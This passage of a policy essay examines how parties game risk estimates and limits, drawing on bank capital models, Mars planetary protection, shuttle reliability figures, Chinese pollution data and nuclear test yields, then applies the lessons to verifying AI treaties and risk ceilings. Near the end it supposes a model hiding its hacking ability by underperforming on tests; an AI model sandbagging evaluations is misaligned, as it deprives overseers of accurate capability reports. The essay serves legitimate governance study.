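The predicted default rates were also lower than the actual ones. Behn and colleagues sorted 237,985 loans under the new system into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate of default risk.

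| Estimated chance of default in a year | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital held per €100 of unsecured loans | Capital needed if estimates had matched defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The underestimates were largest for the supposedly safest loans, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Across all four groups, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if their estimates had matched actual defaults.

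That total probably overstates the shading. Any estimate contains some random error, and sorting loans by the estimate puts many of the accidentally low ones in the lowest group. Part of that group's ninefold gap would therefore appear even if every bank were honest, and the group accounts for €24.4 billion of the €34.7 billion. But random error would also make the estimates in the highest group too high, and defaults there were still 20% above the estimates. The comparison of two banks' estimates for the same company avoids this problem.

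Behn and colleagues also consider whether surprise at the recession explains the low estimates. It should have affected estimates for loans that did not count yet just as much, but those did not have the same downward bias. Because banks might also have moved unusual portfolios into the new system first, the researchers looked only at loans already in the system. They found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year.

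The timing of the bias suggests that banks took account of what supervisors could see. When an existing loan moved into the new system, its estimate did not change noticeably. Loans that banks made in the year after the reform had a larger bias than loans from the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009. A sudden drop in the estimate for an old loan would have attracted attention, but a new loan had no earlier estimate for comparison. Behn and colleagues think banks used the discretion that the rules gave them, for instance by leaving out unfavourable information that loan officers had picked up informally. They do not allege fraud or explicit manipulation.

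### Several banks, one loan

In the United States, groups of banks often share one large loan, and each has to estimate the borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the estimates that 15 large banks gave for 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. Plosser and Santos could compare each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan, so they did not need to wait for defaults.

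Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the chance that a loan would default. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, while the median estimate for a loan was 0.7%. A difference that large could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, and so the capital it requires, by 33%. The effect was stronger for large loans, where a lower estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about.

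A bank with bold managers might hold little capital and also sincerely expect few defaults. To account for this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimates over time and found that they changed as its capital changed. The estimates of weakly capitalised banks also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. If those banks had just been optimistic, they should have charged rates that matched their optimism. A weakness of the evidence is that some banks in the sample were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their required capital. Those banks had less to gain immediately from shading their estimates, although they were building a record that regulators would use to approve their models.

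Most disagreement between banks may still be honest. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) examined nine large US banks and also found that they gave widely different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. A regulator therefore learns very little from seeing one bank estimate 0.5% and another 1% for a single loan. It is much harder to explain as honest disagreement when a bank's estimates are low on hundreds of loans, and lower still when it needs capital.

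### Putting a floor under the estimate

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee decided to limit how much a bank could gain from using its own models. In 2017 it agreed on an *output floor*, which compares the total from the bank's models with the total from standard risk weights that are the same for every bank. The models' total may not count for less than 72.5% of the standard total.

Suppose a bank's assets come to €100 billion under the standard weights and €40 billion under its own models. With a basic capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need €3.2 billion of capital under its own models. The floor raises the asset figure to €72.5 billion and the required capital to €5.8 billion. The bank therefore gains nothing by shading its estimate from €40 billion to €35 billion, and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone shaded it.

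An honest bank with very safe loans also has to hold the extra capital. Once it is at the floor, a very safe loan may require as much capital as a riskier one with the same standard weight, so the bank has a reason to make the riskier loan. The first Basel agreement had created the same problem by putting all corporate loans into a single risk class, and regulators introduced models to solve it. The floor reduces gaming but brings some of that problem back.

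Countries have been slow to adopt the floor. In the European Union it started at 50% in 2025, stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief after that. Britain plans to start at 60% in January 2027. Canada moved faster, then froze its floor at 67.5% in February 2025 because other countries were late and its banks might have been at a disadvantage. In the United States, a 2010 law already holds the largest banks to the higher of two capital calculations, but regulators have been rewriting their plan for the newer Basel rules since 2024. Countries have taken more than a decade to limit shading that was already visible in the German data in 2012, even though they had an existing committee and broadly similar banks.

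### The odds of contaminating Mars

Banks' capital rules use risk estimates to set how much capital a bank must hold, while the clearest precedent for an international cap on a probability comes from space research. Scientists wanted to find out whether Mars had life, and microbes from Earth could have spoiled the search. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, therefore set limits on the probability of contamination. Its policy isn't legally binding, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination, and space agencies use COSPAR's policy as the standard for doing so.

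According to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017), COSPAR's 1964 interim rules limited the chance that a spacecraft would carry living organisms to a planet or crash into it by accident. In 1967, COSPAR replaced them with a cap on the chance of contaminating a planet during its "period of biological exploration", the years when scientists expected to look for life there. For Mars, the cap was 1 in 1,000 for the 20 years from 1968 to 1988.

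This cap covered every country's missions, so COSPAR had to divide it. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 44% of the permitted risk, and all other countries shared the remaining 12%. Each country then divided its share among its missions. The Soviet Union revealed little about how it sterilised its landers, so outsiders could not check whether it stayed within its share.

The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) traces the calculation to work by the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague Sidney Coleman. In simplified form:

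chance of contamination = number of live microbes that reach Mars × chance that any one of them grows there

The full version also includes the chances that a microbe survives the journey and escapes from the spacecraft. Engineers could estimate the number of microbes by wiping surfaces and growing what they found, but they couldn't measure the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars, because nobody had been there.

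NASA assumed that each microbe on its two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, had a 1 in a million chance of growing. Engineers cleaned each lander until it carried about 300,000 bacterial spores, sealed it in a shield and heated it to about 112 °C for some 40 hours. That left an estimated 100 microbes, which gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination per lander. Without the heating, the same calculation would have given 30%.

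The Viking landers found cold, dry soil under strong ultraviolet light, with no clear sign of organic matter. In 1978 the Space Science Board, a group of outside scientists that advised NASA, lowered the estimated chance of growth to less than 1 in 10 billion for the top few centimetres of soil outside the polar regions. For deeper soil, it put the chance at up to 1 in 100 million.

| Lander | Live microbes | Assumed chance of growth | Estimated chance of contamination |
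|---|---|---|---|
| Viking, heated | 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Viking, not heated | 300,000 | 1 in a million | 3 in 10 |
| Same lander, not heated, 1978 surface value | 300,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 3 in 100,000 |
| Same lander, not heated, 1978 value for deeper soil | 300,000 | 1 in 100 million | 3 in 1,000 |

With the new surface value, an unheated lander scored better than a heated one had before. Whether the most expensive part of sterilisation was needed depended almost entirely on an input that nobody could test. The 1978 values also removed any need to decontaminate exploratory craft sent to Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune.

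NASA then looked for ways to simplify its procedures and rely less on mathematical models, according to the National Academies. In 1984 COSPAR accepted a new system with categories based on the destination and the type of mission. A flight to a place of no interest for the origin of life faces few requirements or none, while a Mars lander faces strict ones. In 1994 COSPAR set a limit for Mars landers that do not search for life, based on a spore count that engineers can measure rather than an estimated probability. The limit was 300,000 spores, about what Viking had carried before heating. Landers that do search for life had to come close to the level Viking reached after heating.

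Some features of this story look like gaming. NASA had to pay for sterilisation and design parts that could survive the heat, so it benefited when its advisers lowered the estimated chance of growth. The permitted risk could stay the same on paper while the duty to sterilise disappeared. The evidence from Viking supported a lower estimate but could not show that it should be 10,000 times lower.

This evidence still doesn't justify calling the change mainly gaming. The estimates of growth had been falling for years as scientists learned more about Mars, and the largest revision followed the first successful measurements on the surface. Outside scientists, not the engineers who had to meet the limit, made that revision and published their values. New evidence explains well why the estimates fell. Convenience may have influenced how far they fell, but the record doesn't let us separate its effect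 from that of the evidence.

Later discoveries partly reversed the trend. In 2002 COSPAR defined "special regions" of Mars where water might let microbes from Earth grow, and set stricter rules for landing there. In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found ice a few centimetres below the surface. The 1978 values may have been reasonable for most of the planet but too optimistic for its wettest places.

COSPAR kept a probability limit for Jupiter's moon Europa, capping the chance of contaminating the ocean beneath its ice at 1 in 10,000 per mission. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended replacing the probability calculation with a series of yes-or-no questions, because the calculation multiplied several factors that nobody knew well.

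### The shuttle's failure rate

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident, and he examined NASA's estimates of the shuttle's reliability in an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

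No regulator had set a ceiling on this risk, but NASA had reasons to want a low estimate. The figure of 1 in 100,000 appeared in safety data for launches that would carry plutonium power sources, where a crash could spread radioactive material. NASA also needed Congress to keep funding the programme.

The past record of similar rockets did not support the managers' figure. A safety officer at the launch site had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that mature designs might fail 1 time in 50, and that special care might bring this below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people. They said the success rate of a crewed vehicle was necessarily very close to 100%, but this described how safe such a vehicle ought to be.

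Feynman found the same spread in estimates for the shuttle's main engines:

- NASA management said they would fail in 1 flight in 100,000.
- Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000.
- NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300.
- An independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011. Two crews were lost, on Challenger and on Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in a million. If it had been 1 in 100, the chance would have been 39%. The engineers' estimate was far closer, though it may have been optimistic for the early flights. Looking back in 2011, NASA analysts estimated the risk at about 1 in 10 for those flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones.

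However, the most pessimistic person was not always right. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle. With a failure rate of 2 in 100, the chance of no such loss would have been only 7%, although engineers did improve the engines along the way.

Before Challenger, the shuttle's flight record was too short to settle the argument. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and a vehicle with a 1 in 100 risk on each flight has a 79% chance of doing that. The useful evidence came from flights that had nearly gone wrong. On several, hot gas had burned partway through the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case a third of the way to the centre of the rubber cord that formed the seal. NASA described this as a safety factor of three, because in a test the seal had failed only when cut all the way to the centre. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to burn at all,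 so any burning meant the engineers did not understand the design.

He offered two explanations for the managers' figure, without claiming to know which was true. They may have exaggerated to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly talked to their engineers. Either way, anyone relying on it had a number that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

### What carries over to AI

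An AI developer under a risk ceiling would be in much the same position as a bank short of capital. It would have a detailed model with many defensible choices, like the cyber estimates researchers have already built, and a large reward for a lower result. The bank studies suggest that regulators should expect developers to consistently underestimate risk, mostly without lying, and to do so most when they have the most to gain. A developer that is close to the ceiling, or about to launch a product to catch up with a rival, deserves a closer look than one well below it.

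Plosser and Santos's method could also work for AI because it can be used without a disaster having happened. A regulator could ask every developer to estimate the risk from the same publicly available model, then compare each answer with the developer's estimate for its own model. If a developer put the public model's risk at 1 in 10,000 and that of its own, slightly more capable model at 1 in 100,000, it would have to explain which safeguards account for the difference. The comparison would be much weaker than in banking, because there are only a handful of leading developers and they have no equivalent of the thousands of loans that banks share. Developers might also exaggerate the risk of a public model to hurt a competitor.

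Feynman's approach is easier to copy. He asked engineers and managers separately, and their answers differed by a factor of up to 1,000. An AI regulator could collect confidential estimates from the people who train and test a model and compare them with the figure in the company's submission. Staff who own shares in the company may be biased in the same direction as its managers, so disagreement between the two groups should worry the regulator more than agreement should reassure it.

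An AI treaty with a floor like the one in the Basel rules would need a standard calculation to compare developers' estimates with. Bank regulators had used fixed risk weights since 1988 and could base them on decades of loan losses. Treaty negotiators would have to invent a standard calculation for AI, and a poor one would penalize careful developers while failing to stop careless ones. COSPAR avoided the estimate altogether by switching to spore counts, which worked because fewer spores clearly mean less contamination. Training compute and test scores are less closely related to harm.

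The biggest difference between bank loans and AI catastrophes is the number of bad outcomes. The lowest-risk group in the German data contained about 59,000 loan records. The banks' estimates implied roughly 36 defaults among them, but there were about 315, too many to explain by chance. Suppose that 50 AI systems each have a 9 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that their developers report 1 in a million. Those estimates would be too low by a factor of nine, about the same as the banks'. Yet there would be a 99.5% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, in which case every developer would have a perfect record despite understating the risk.

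## Which kind of gaming is easier to detect

Losses, defaults and accidents eventually exposed the low risk figures at the banks and at NASA. An AI regulator would want to find out sooner, and its chances depend on whether anyone can see the fact that determines whether a party complied, whether the evidence shows intent, whether an outsider can collect it without the party's cooperation, and how long this takes.

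| What the party games | Is the fact visible? | Can outsiders show intent? | Can they do it without cooperation? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compute count | Yes, if auditors see records of the whole project | Seldom, because saving money explains most of the same choices | Only roughly, from chips and power use | Weeks, once auditors have the records |
| A capability score | Yes, if testers can run the model under fixed conditions | Sometimes, if a little retraining brings the ability back | Only for released models | Days or weeks after testers get access |
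| A definition | Usually, because the party defends its conduct openly | Often, by comparing the conduct with its stated purpose | Often | Months to notice, years to get a ruling |
| Small steps | Yes, one step at a time | Only once there is a pattern | Often for releases, seldom for internal use | Days for a step, years for the pattern |
| A risk estimate | The number is visible, but the risk is not | Sometimes, from rejected drafts or inputs that all lean one way | Hardly ever | Months for a review, and outcomes may never tell |

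These are rough judgements. Gaming a limit through its definitions or in small steps is usually the easiest to notice, because the party acts in the open and argues that it did nothing wrong. Other governments knew what Iran was enriching, for example. It is harder to get those governments to agree that the conduct defeats the limit. Compute counts and test scores are hard to see from outside, but an auditor with inside access can check them fairly quickly. A risk estimate stays uncertain even after an auditor has read all the supporting documents.

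Intent is hard to show in all five cases. Statistics can sometimes help, by revealing patterns that honest reporting would rarely produce.

### Readings that pile up below a cutoff

One such pattern is *bunching*, an excess of reported values just on the permitted side of a threshold. Some of the best evidence comes from air pollution data in China. From 2000, large cities published a daily pollution index, and a day at or below 100 counted as a "blue-sky day". A city needed at least 80% blue-sky days a year to qualify for a national award from 2003, and 85% from 2007, according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a study of 37 cities. Officials' promotions depended partly on these results, and the cities reported their own data.

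In *Effortless Perfection* (2014), Ghanem and Zhang looked for a sudden break at the cutoff in daily pollution data from 2001 to 2010, comparing how common readings were just below it and just above it. Officials can't control how weather affects pollution, so a city that reports honestly should have about as many days slightly over the cutoff as slightly under it. About half of the cities had suspiciously many days slightly under.

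In a 2013 version of the paper, Ghanem and Zhang flagged 61 of 111 cities, when only five or six would be expected by chance. The break appeared in the figures for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across), the main pollutant on 74% of the days that missed the standard. It did not appear for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined whether a day met the standard. This difference makes a quirk of the monitoring equipment a less likely explanation.

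Ghanem and Zhang tested the underlying pollution levels, which were confidential, rather than the published index. The index is calculated from those levels with a formula whose slope changes at certain points, and this can create a break in the distribution of scores even when a city reports honestly. An AI regulator that looked only at published scores could mistake a similar break for gaming.

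A city could lower its reported daily PM10 average without inventing a number. The average required only 12 hours of valid readings, so the city could leave out the worst hours and blame faulty equipment. Suspicious reports were more likely on days with good visibility, when a low figure was believable. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that 4% to 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year involved manipulation.

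Bunching can also happen without false reporting. Some cities temporarily closed factories to reach their target, which did reduce pollution. Ghanem and Zhang argue that such measures could pile up readings below the cutoff but could not produce a sharp break exactly at it, because no city controls its air that precisely.

An AI developer can control its training compute precisely, so if six companies each stop at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the pattern shows only that they paid attention to the rule. Test scores, like air pollution readings, vary by chance, so a break in their distribution at the limit would be stronger evidence of gaming. A risk estimate just below the ceiling is weaker evidence, because a developer that adds safeguards until its estimate passes will often finish there even if it never shades an input.

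There are also very few AI developers. Suppose that, without gaming, a model close to a line is equally likely to fall on either side. The chance that five out of five models fall below it is 1 in 32, or about 0.03. For four out of four, the chance is 1 in 16, or about 0.06, so a regulator with only four models could never reach the usual 0.05 standard for statistical significance, even if all four fell below the line.

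Gaming is also harder to detect in small samples. If gaming raises the chance of landing below the line from 50% to 80%, all five models will fall below it only about a third of the time. With 20 models, a regulator could treat 15 or more below the line as significant, and gaming on this scale would produce that result about 80% of the time. But a regulator might wait years for 20 models to come close to the same AI line, and the line would probably change before then. By comparison, the ten-year Chinese data could include more than 3,600 daily readings from each city.

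If a party subtracts the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution moves down but stays smooth, with no break to find. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found a way to detect this kind of shading. Between 2012 and 2014, the Chinese government connected existing monitors to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time. The researchers compared reports from 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city made the change.

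When monitoring was automated, reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the post-automation average. Satellite measurements of the haze showed no jump on those dates, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the change separately for 74 cities and found significant under-reporting in 33. The new system also required 20 hours of readings a day instead of 12, so the rise in reported PM10 cannot be used to tell which cities had falsified figures and which had only left out bad hours.

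Unlike the bunching test, the satellites provided a second measurement that the cities didn't control. For training compute, the nearest equivalents would be a cloud company's billing records or a power meter at the data centre. Even with daily public data, detection was slow in China. Outsiders began to question Beijing's figures publicly in 2008, years after the incentives began, and the government did not start automating the monitors until 2012.

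### The dispute over 150 kilotons

Governments can also argue for years about whether anyone crossed a clear limit. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries followed it from 1976, although neither had ratified it. Because nobody can predict the size of an explosion exactly, an understanding attached to the treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

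The number was a political compromise. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The US defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could monitor all three levels.

Those stations could not measure an explosion's size, or *yield*, directly. American analysts averaged the strength of the seismic waves at many stations and converted the average into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. The hot rock deep below Nevada absorbs much of the energy in these waves. The rock below the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is colder and transmits them better, so the same bomb looks bigger there. The United States had seen the same effect in Alaska in 1965, when the Nevada formula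 gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test.

Analysts therefore had to subtract a correction for the rock, and the verdict depended on its size. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, uses a scale on which magnitude rises by 0.79 for each tenfold increase in yield. He cites a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the two sites for explosions in the same type of rock. With a difference of 0.35, the arithmetic looks like this:

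| Correction applied | Apparent size of a 150-kiloton Soviet test | True size of a test that appears to be 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 415 kilotons | About 54 kilotons |
| Half | About 250 kilotons | About 90 kilotons |
| Full | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

At first the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well over the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. A legal test of 100 or 140 kilotons could therefore look like a violation (see table).

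Critics of the treaty saw the correction as the manipulation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging the Soviet Union. Tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now appeared to comply, and within a year the Soviets seemed to be testing at about twice the limit again. Outside observers may be unable to tell whether a government is correcting an error or excusing a violation, since both lower the estimate.

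During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Some scientists rejected the charge. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that failure to account properly for geology had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating.

In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. All the estimates were within the range that random error would produce if every test had complied. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will measure slightly higher.

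Officials had also told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, because the estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two. That range covers 95% of measurements, and the rest are split evenly above and below it, so a 300-kiloton test would have about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a cheating country cannot exploit random error, because it cannot know which way the error will go. A 200-kiloton test would have about a one in five chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less, but the chance that ten such tests would all do so is less than one in a million. Even if inspectors waited for a reading above 300 kilotons before accusing the country, they would have nearly a three in four chance of getting one in ten tests.

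This reasoning applies only to random error. A wrong correction for the rock shifts every estimate in the same direction, so averaging more tests does not remove it. The fix was to calibrate the site by measuring explosions whose size both sides knew. Under the treaty, each country would hand over geological data and the yields of two tests for each area, but only after ratification. The US Senate delayed ratification partly because senators doubted the measurements, and the countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

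That year each country let the other measure one of its tests on site. The American team used a cable that the shock wave crushes as it spreads, a method the Reagan administration preferred to seismology. Press reports put the team's reading of the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department said the test complied, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons. American officials were probably right, since the cable method was accurate only to within about 30%, but Soviet tests that measured slightly high deserved the same allowance for error.

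In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the US government dropped the word "likely" and said only that past evidence "suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules on 1 June, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with leading to ratification that December.

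Later measurements supported the Soviet side. Sykes recalculated the yields at the main Soviet site from two kinds of seismic wave. For 66 explosions above 10 kilotons, his combined estimates had a typical margin of error of about 14%. The largest underground test there was 193 kilotons, in July 1973, a year before the treaty. This contradicts the claims of 300-kiloton tests there but does not by itself rule out smaller breaches.

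Van der Vink and Paine think that opponents of a full test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They point out that the institutions that judged whether the treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. Van der Vink and Paine had a stake too, since van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for an environmental group that ran its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But the Office of Technology Assessment reached similar technical conclusions, and no one answered its statistical argument at the hearing where officials attacked its report.

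The main lesson for AI is that a rival checking a limit from outside may have to estimate what the developer can measure. A developer can count the operations in a training run, but a foreign government might have to infer them from the data centre's size, its power use and an assumption about how heavily the chips were used. Whoever chooses that assumption could make the run appear to break the limit or comply with it. The accuser can therefore game a limit too, especially if it wants a reason to leave the agreement.

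Governments could deal with this by calibrating their outside estimates. Each could let the other observe one training run of known size and compare an estimate made from outside with the true count. They would need to do this when the agreement starts, before any accusation.

### Why quiet years do not confirm a low risk

Under a risk ceiling, a regulator can't check a very low risk estimate by waiting to see whether the disaster happens. If a developer reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the regulator would need about 30,000 years without an event to support that claim at the usual 95% confidence, because the chance of seeing no event in that time at that level of risk is about 5% (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05).

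A false risk estimate can seem accurate for a long time. If the reported annual risk is 1 in 10,000 but the true risk is 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without an incident is still 0.99^10, or about 90%.

Watching many systems at once would help if their risks were independent, but a hundred systems would still take three centuries to supply 30,000 system-years, which is far too slow. They would probably also use similar training methods and safeguards, so one hidden flaw could affect most of them.

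A disaster would be strong evidence that the risk had been underestimated, but it would come too late. The chance of at least one disaster within five years is 4.9% if the annual risk is 1 in 100, about a hundred times the 0.05% chance if the annual risk is 1 in 10,000.

Regulators can learn more by testing the smaller steps inside an estimate, because some of those happen often enough to measure. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation. For example, a developer might assume that attackers get past its safeguards 10% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If an independent team made 20 separate attempts, it would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least five times, compared with 4% if the developer's figure were right. A few weeks of testing can therefore expose a false input that would take centuries to detect from the number of disasters.

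This works poorly for inputs such as how many groups will try to cause a pandemic. Jackson and colleagues also warn that as more attackers use AI, researchers will find fewer recent attacks carried out without it, and so lose the natural baseline for measuring how much AI adds.

### Six inputs that all lean the same way

A set of inputs can look wrong even when no single input does. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies six factors, and an independent panel has given a central value and a range for each. Each of the developer's values is one standard deviation below the panel's central value on a logarithmic scale. An honest value would be at least that low about 16% of the time, so an auditor who checks the inputs separately has little reason to object to any of them.

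The six deviations add up to 6 standard deviations. If honest errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.45, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Measured against that spread, the developer's total is 6 ÷ 2.45, or about 2.4 standard deviations, below the centre. The chance of an honest total that low is about 0.007, or 1 in 140.

If one standard deviation means a factor of two, the result is the same 64-fold reduction as in the cyber estimate.

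The test depends on having an independent, accurate reference. If the developer supplies both its inputs and the range of reasonable values, it can set the range so that its inputs fall in the middle. If the panel is too pessimistic, an honest developer will seem to be shading every input, as compliant Soviet nuclear tests seemed too large when analysts assumed the rock was like Nevada's. Comparing rival developers' answers, as researchers compared banks that shared a loan, would provide only a limited reference.

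Honest inputs may not be independent either, because an analyst who thinks a system is fairly harmless will tend to choose low values throughout. If the errors in each pair of inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total rises from 2.45 to about 4.6. The total of the same six inputs is then only 1.3 standard deviations low, and a total at least that low would occur by chance almost 10% of the time. A regulator should therefore treat a low total as a reason to ask for evidence, not as proof that the developer intended to mislead.

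Mild shading would also pass. If each input is only half a standard deviation low, the total is 1.2 standard deviations low (p about 0.11), but the estimate still falls eightfold. The pattern may emerge over several reports. Four reports shaded this way contain 24 low inputs, which together are again 2.4 standard deviations low if the errors in each report are independent. They usually won't be, since the same team will probably reuse many of its assumptions.

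### A concrete metric or a written case

Larsen and colleagues prefer a cap on pretraining loss to a promised safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough) because loss is a concrete metric. The same reason applies to other measurements, since an auditor can rerun a test but has to make a better argument to challenge a long one.

They also think that a reasonable third party could fairly easily prepare one dataset for testing every leading company's models. This would stop developers from choosing text that suits them, but skilled auditors would still be necessary.

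There is a reasonable case, however, that a shaded risk estimate is easier to detect, because every input needs a written value and reason. An auditor can compare this year's report with last year's, find the assumption that changed and ask who changed it. The log of assumptions that Jackson and colleagues recommend would make this easier. A model that underperforms on a test or a computing cluster that its owner never declared may leave no document to find.

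A written trail makes intent easier to show. If a developer's files contain a message asking for the lowest of several estimates, the auditor doesn't need statistics to show it. Technical records seldom contain such direct evidence of motive.

But this argument depends on comparing a declared estimate with an undeclared computer. A company that hides a cluster will not file a risk report on the model it trains there, while one that declares its training runs will also leave a written trail of logs, code and invoices. When both the compute and the risk estimate are declared, an auditor can recalculate the compute and get close to the true number. The auditor can also identify a doubtful assumption in the risk estimate, but may have no true number to replace it with.

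The best example for people who distrust metrics is a model that hides an ability. On AISI's cyber range, a few runs can miss a weak ability even when the model isn't underperforming deliberately, and deliberate underperformance is harder to catch. But risk estimates also rely on test scores. A model that hides its hacking ability during testing will seem safer under both a red line and a risk ceiling, so replacing the line with a ceiling does not remove the problem.

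The metric therefore makes it easier to establish what happened, while the written case makes it somewhat easier to establish why. The latter advantage depends on who is allowed to read the files. A regulator can demand a company's internal messages in a domestic court case, but it can't expect a rival government to hand over its internal messages.

### When a state does not cooperate

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be designed so that others can verify and independently audit them. Auditing requires access, which a secretive state may refuse.

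Scholefield and colleagues reviewed methods that need different amounts of cooperation. Chip makers could report who buys their chips, and cloud companies could check their customers' identities and report how much computing each customer uses. Chips could carry identifiers for an international register. Researchers still need to establish whether some of the hardware methods would work, and governments might have to modify or retire chips already in use.

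Other methods do not need the state's help. Satellites and infrared cameras can find large data centres, power use can suggest how busy they are, and customs and financial records can reveal equipment shipments. A treaty could add challenge inspections, which members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request when they suspect a violation. These still need some cooperation, because the state has to accept the rule in advance and then let the inspectors in.

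Outsiders can learn mostly about capacity in this way. For example, satellite images might reveal a data centre, and analysts might work out that it holds 10,000 chips like Nvidia's A100. If the chips run at 40% of full speed, they perform about 7.6 × 10^23 operations a week and could reach the 10^25 line in about 13 weeks. The analysts still would not know whether the site had trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or answered customers' questions.

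Nuclear tests were easier to detect from a distance. In 1985 a seismic array in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away. No known signal reveals the size of a training run at that distance. Even for explosions, detection became harder as the limit fell. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that no method of evasion was credible above 10 kilotons, but that monitors could not confidently identify muffled tests below 1 or 2 kilotons. Lower limits on compute would probably be harder to monitor too, since a huge data centre is much easier to find than a small cluster in an ordinary building. Treaty drafts that set limits at 10^21 or 10^23 FLOP would be far harder to check from outside than those at 10^25 or above.

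Detecting whether a state is gaming a capability limit depends almost entirely on access to its models. Foreign testers can examine a model that a state releases, but not one that it uses only inside its own military. Scholefield and colleagues note that even friendly governments may have to accept one another's test results, because an AI safety institute may get full access only to models from its own country. Outsiders can still see small steps and definitional loopholes in public products, but they may see none of the steps if a state keeps its best systems internal.

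Gaming is hardest to detect under a risk ceiling. A secretive state can submit a complete, well-organised report, but outsiders will have no independent values for the most important inputs, such as how well the state guards its models against theft. They could make their own estimate, but the state could dismiss it as guesswork. The two sides would be like American and Soviet officials before 1988, who disagreed about the size of Soviet nuclear tests and had no explosion of known size to settle the matter.

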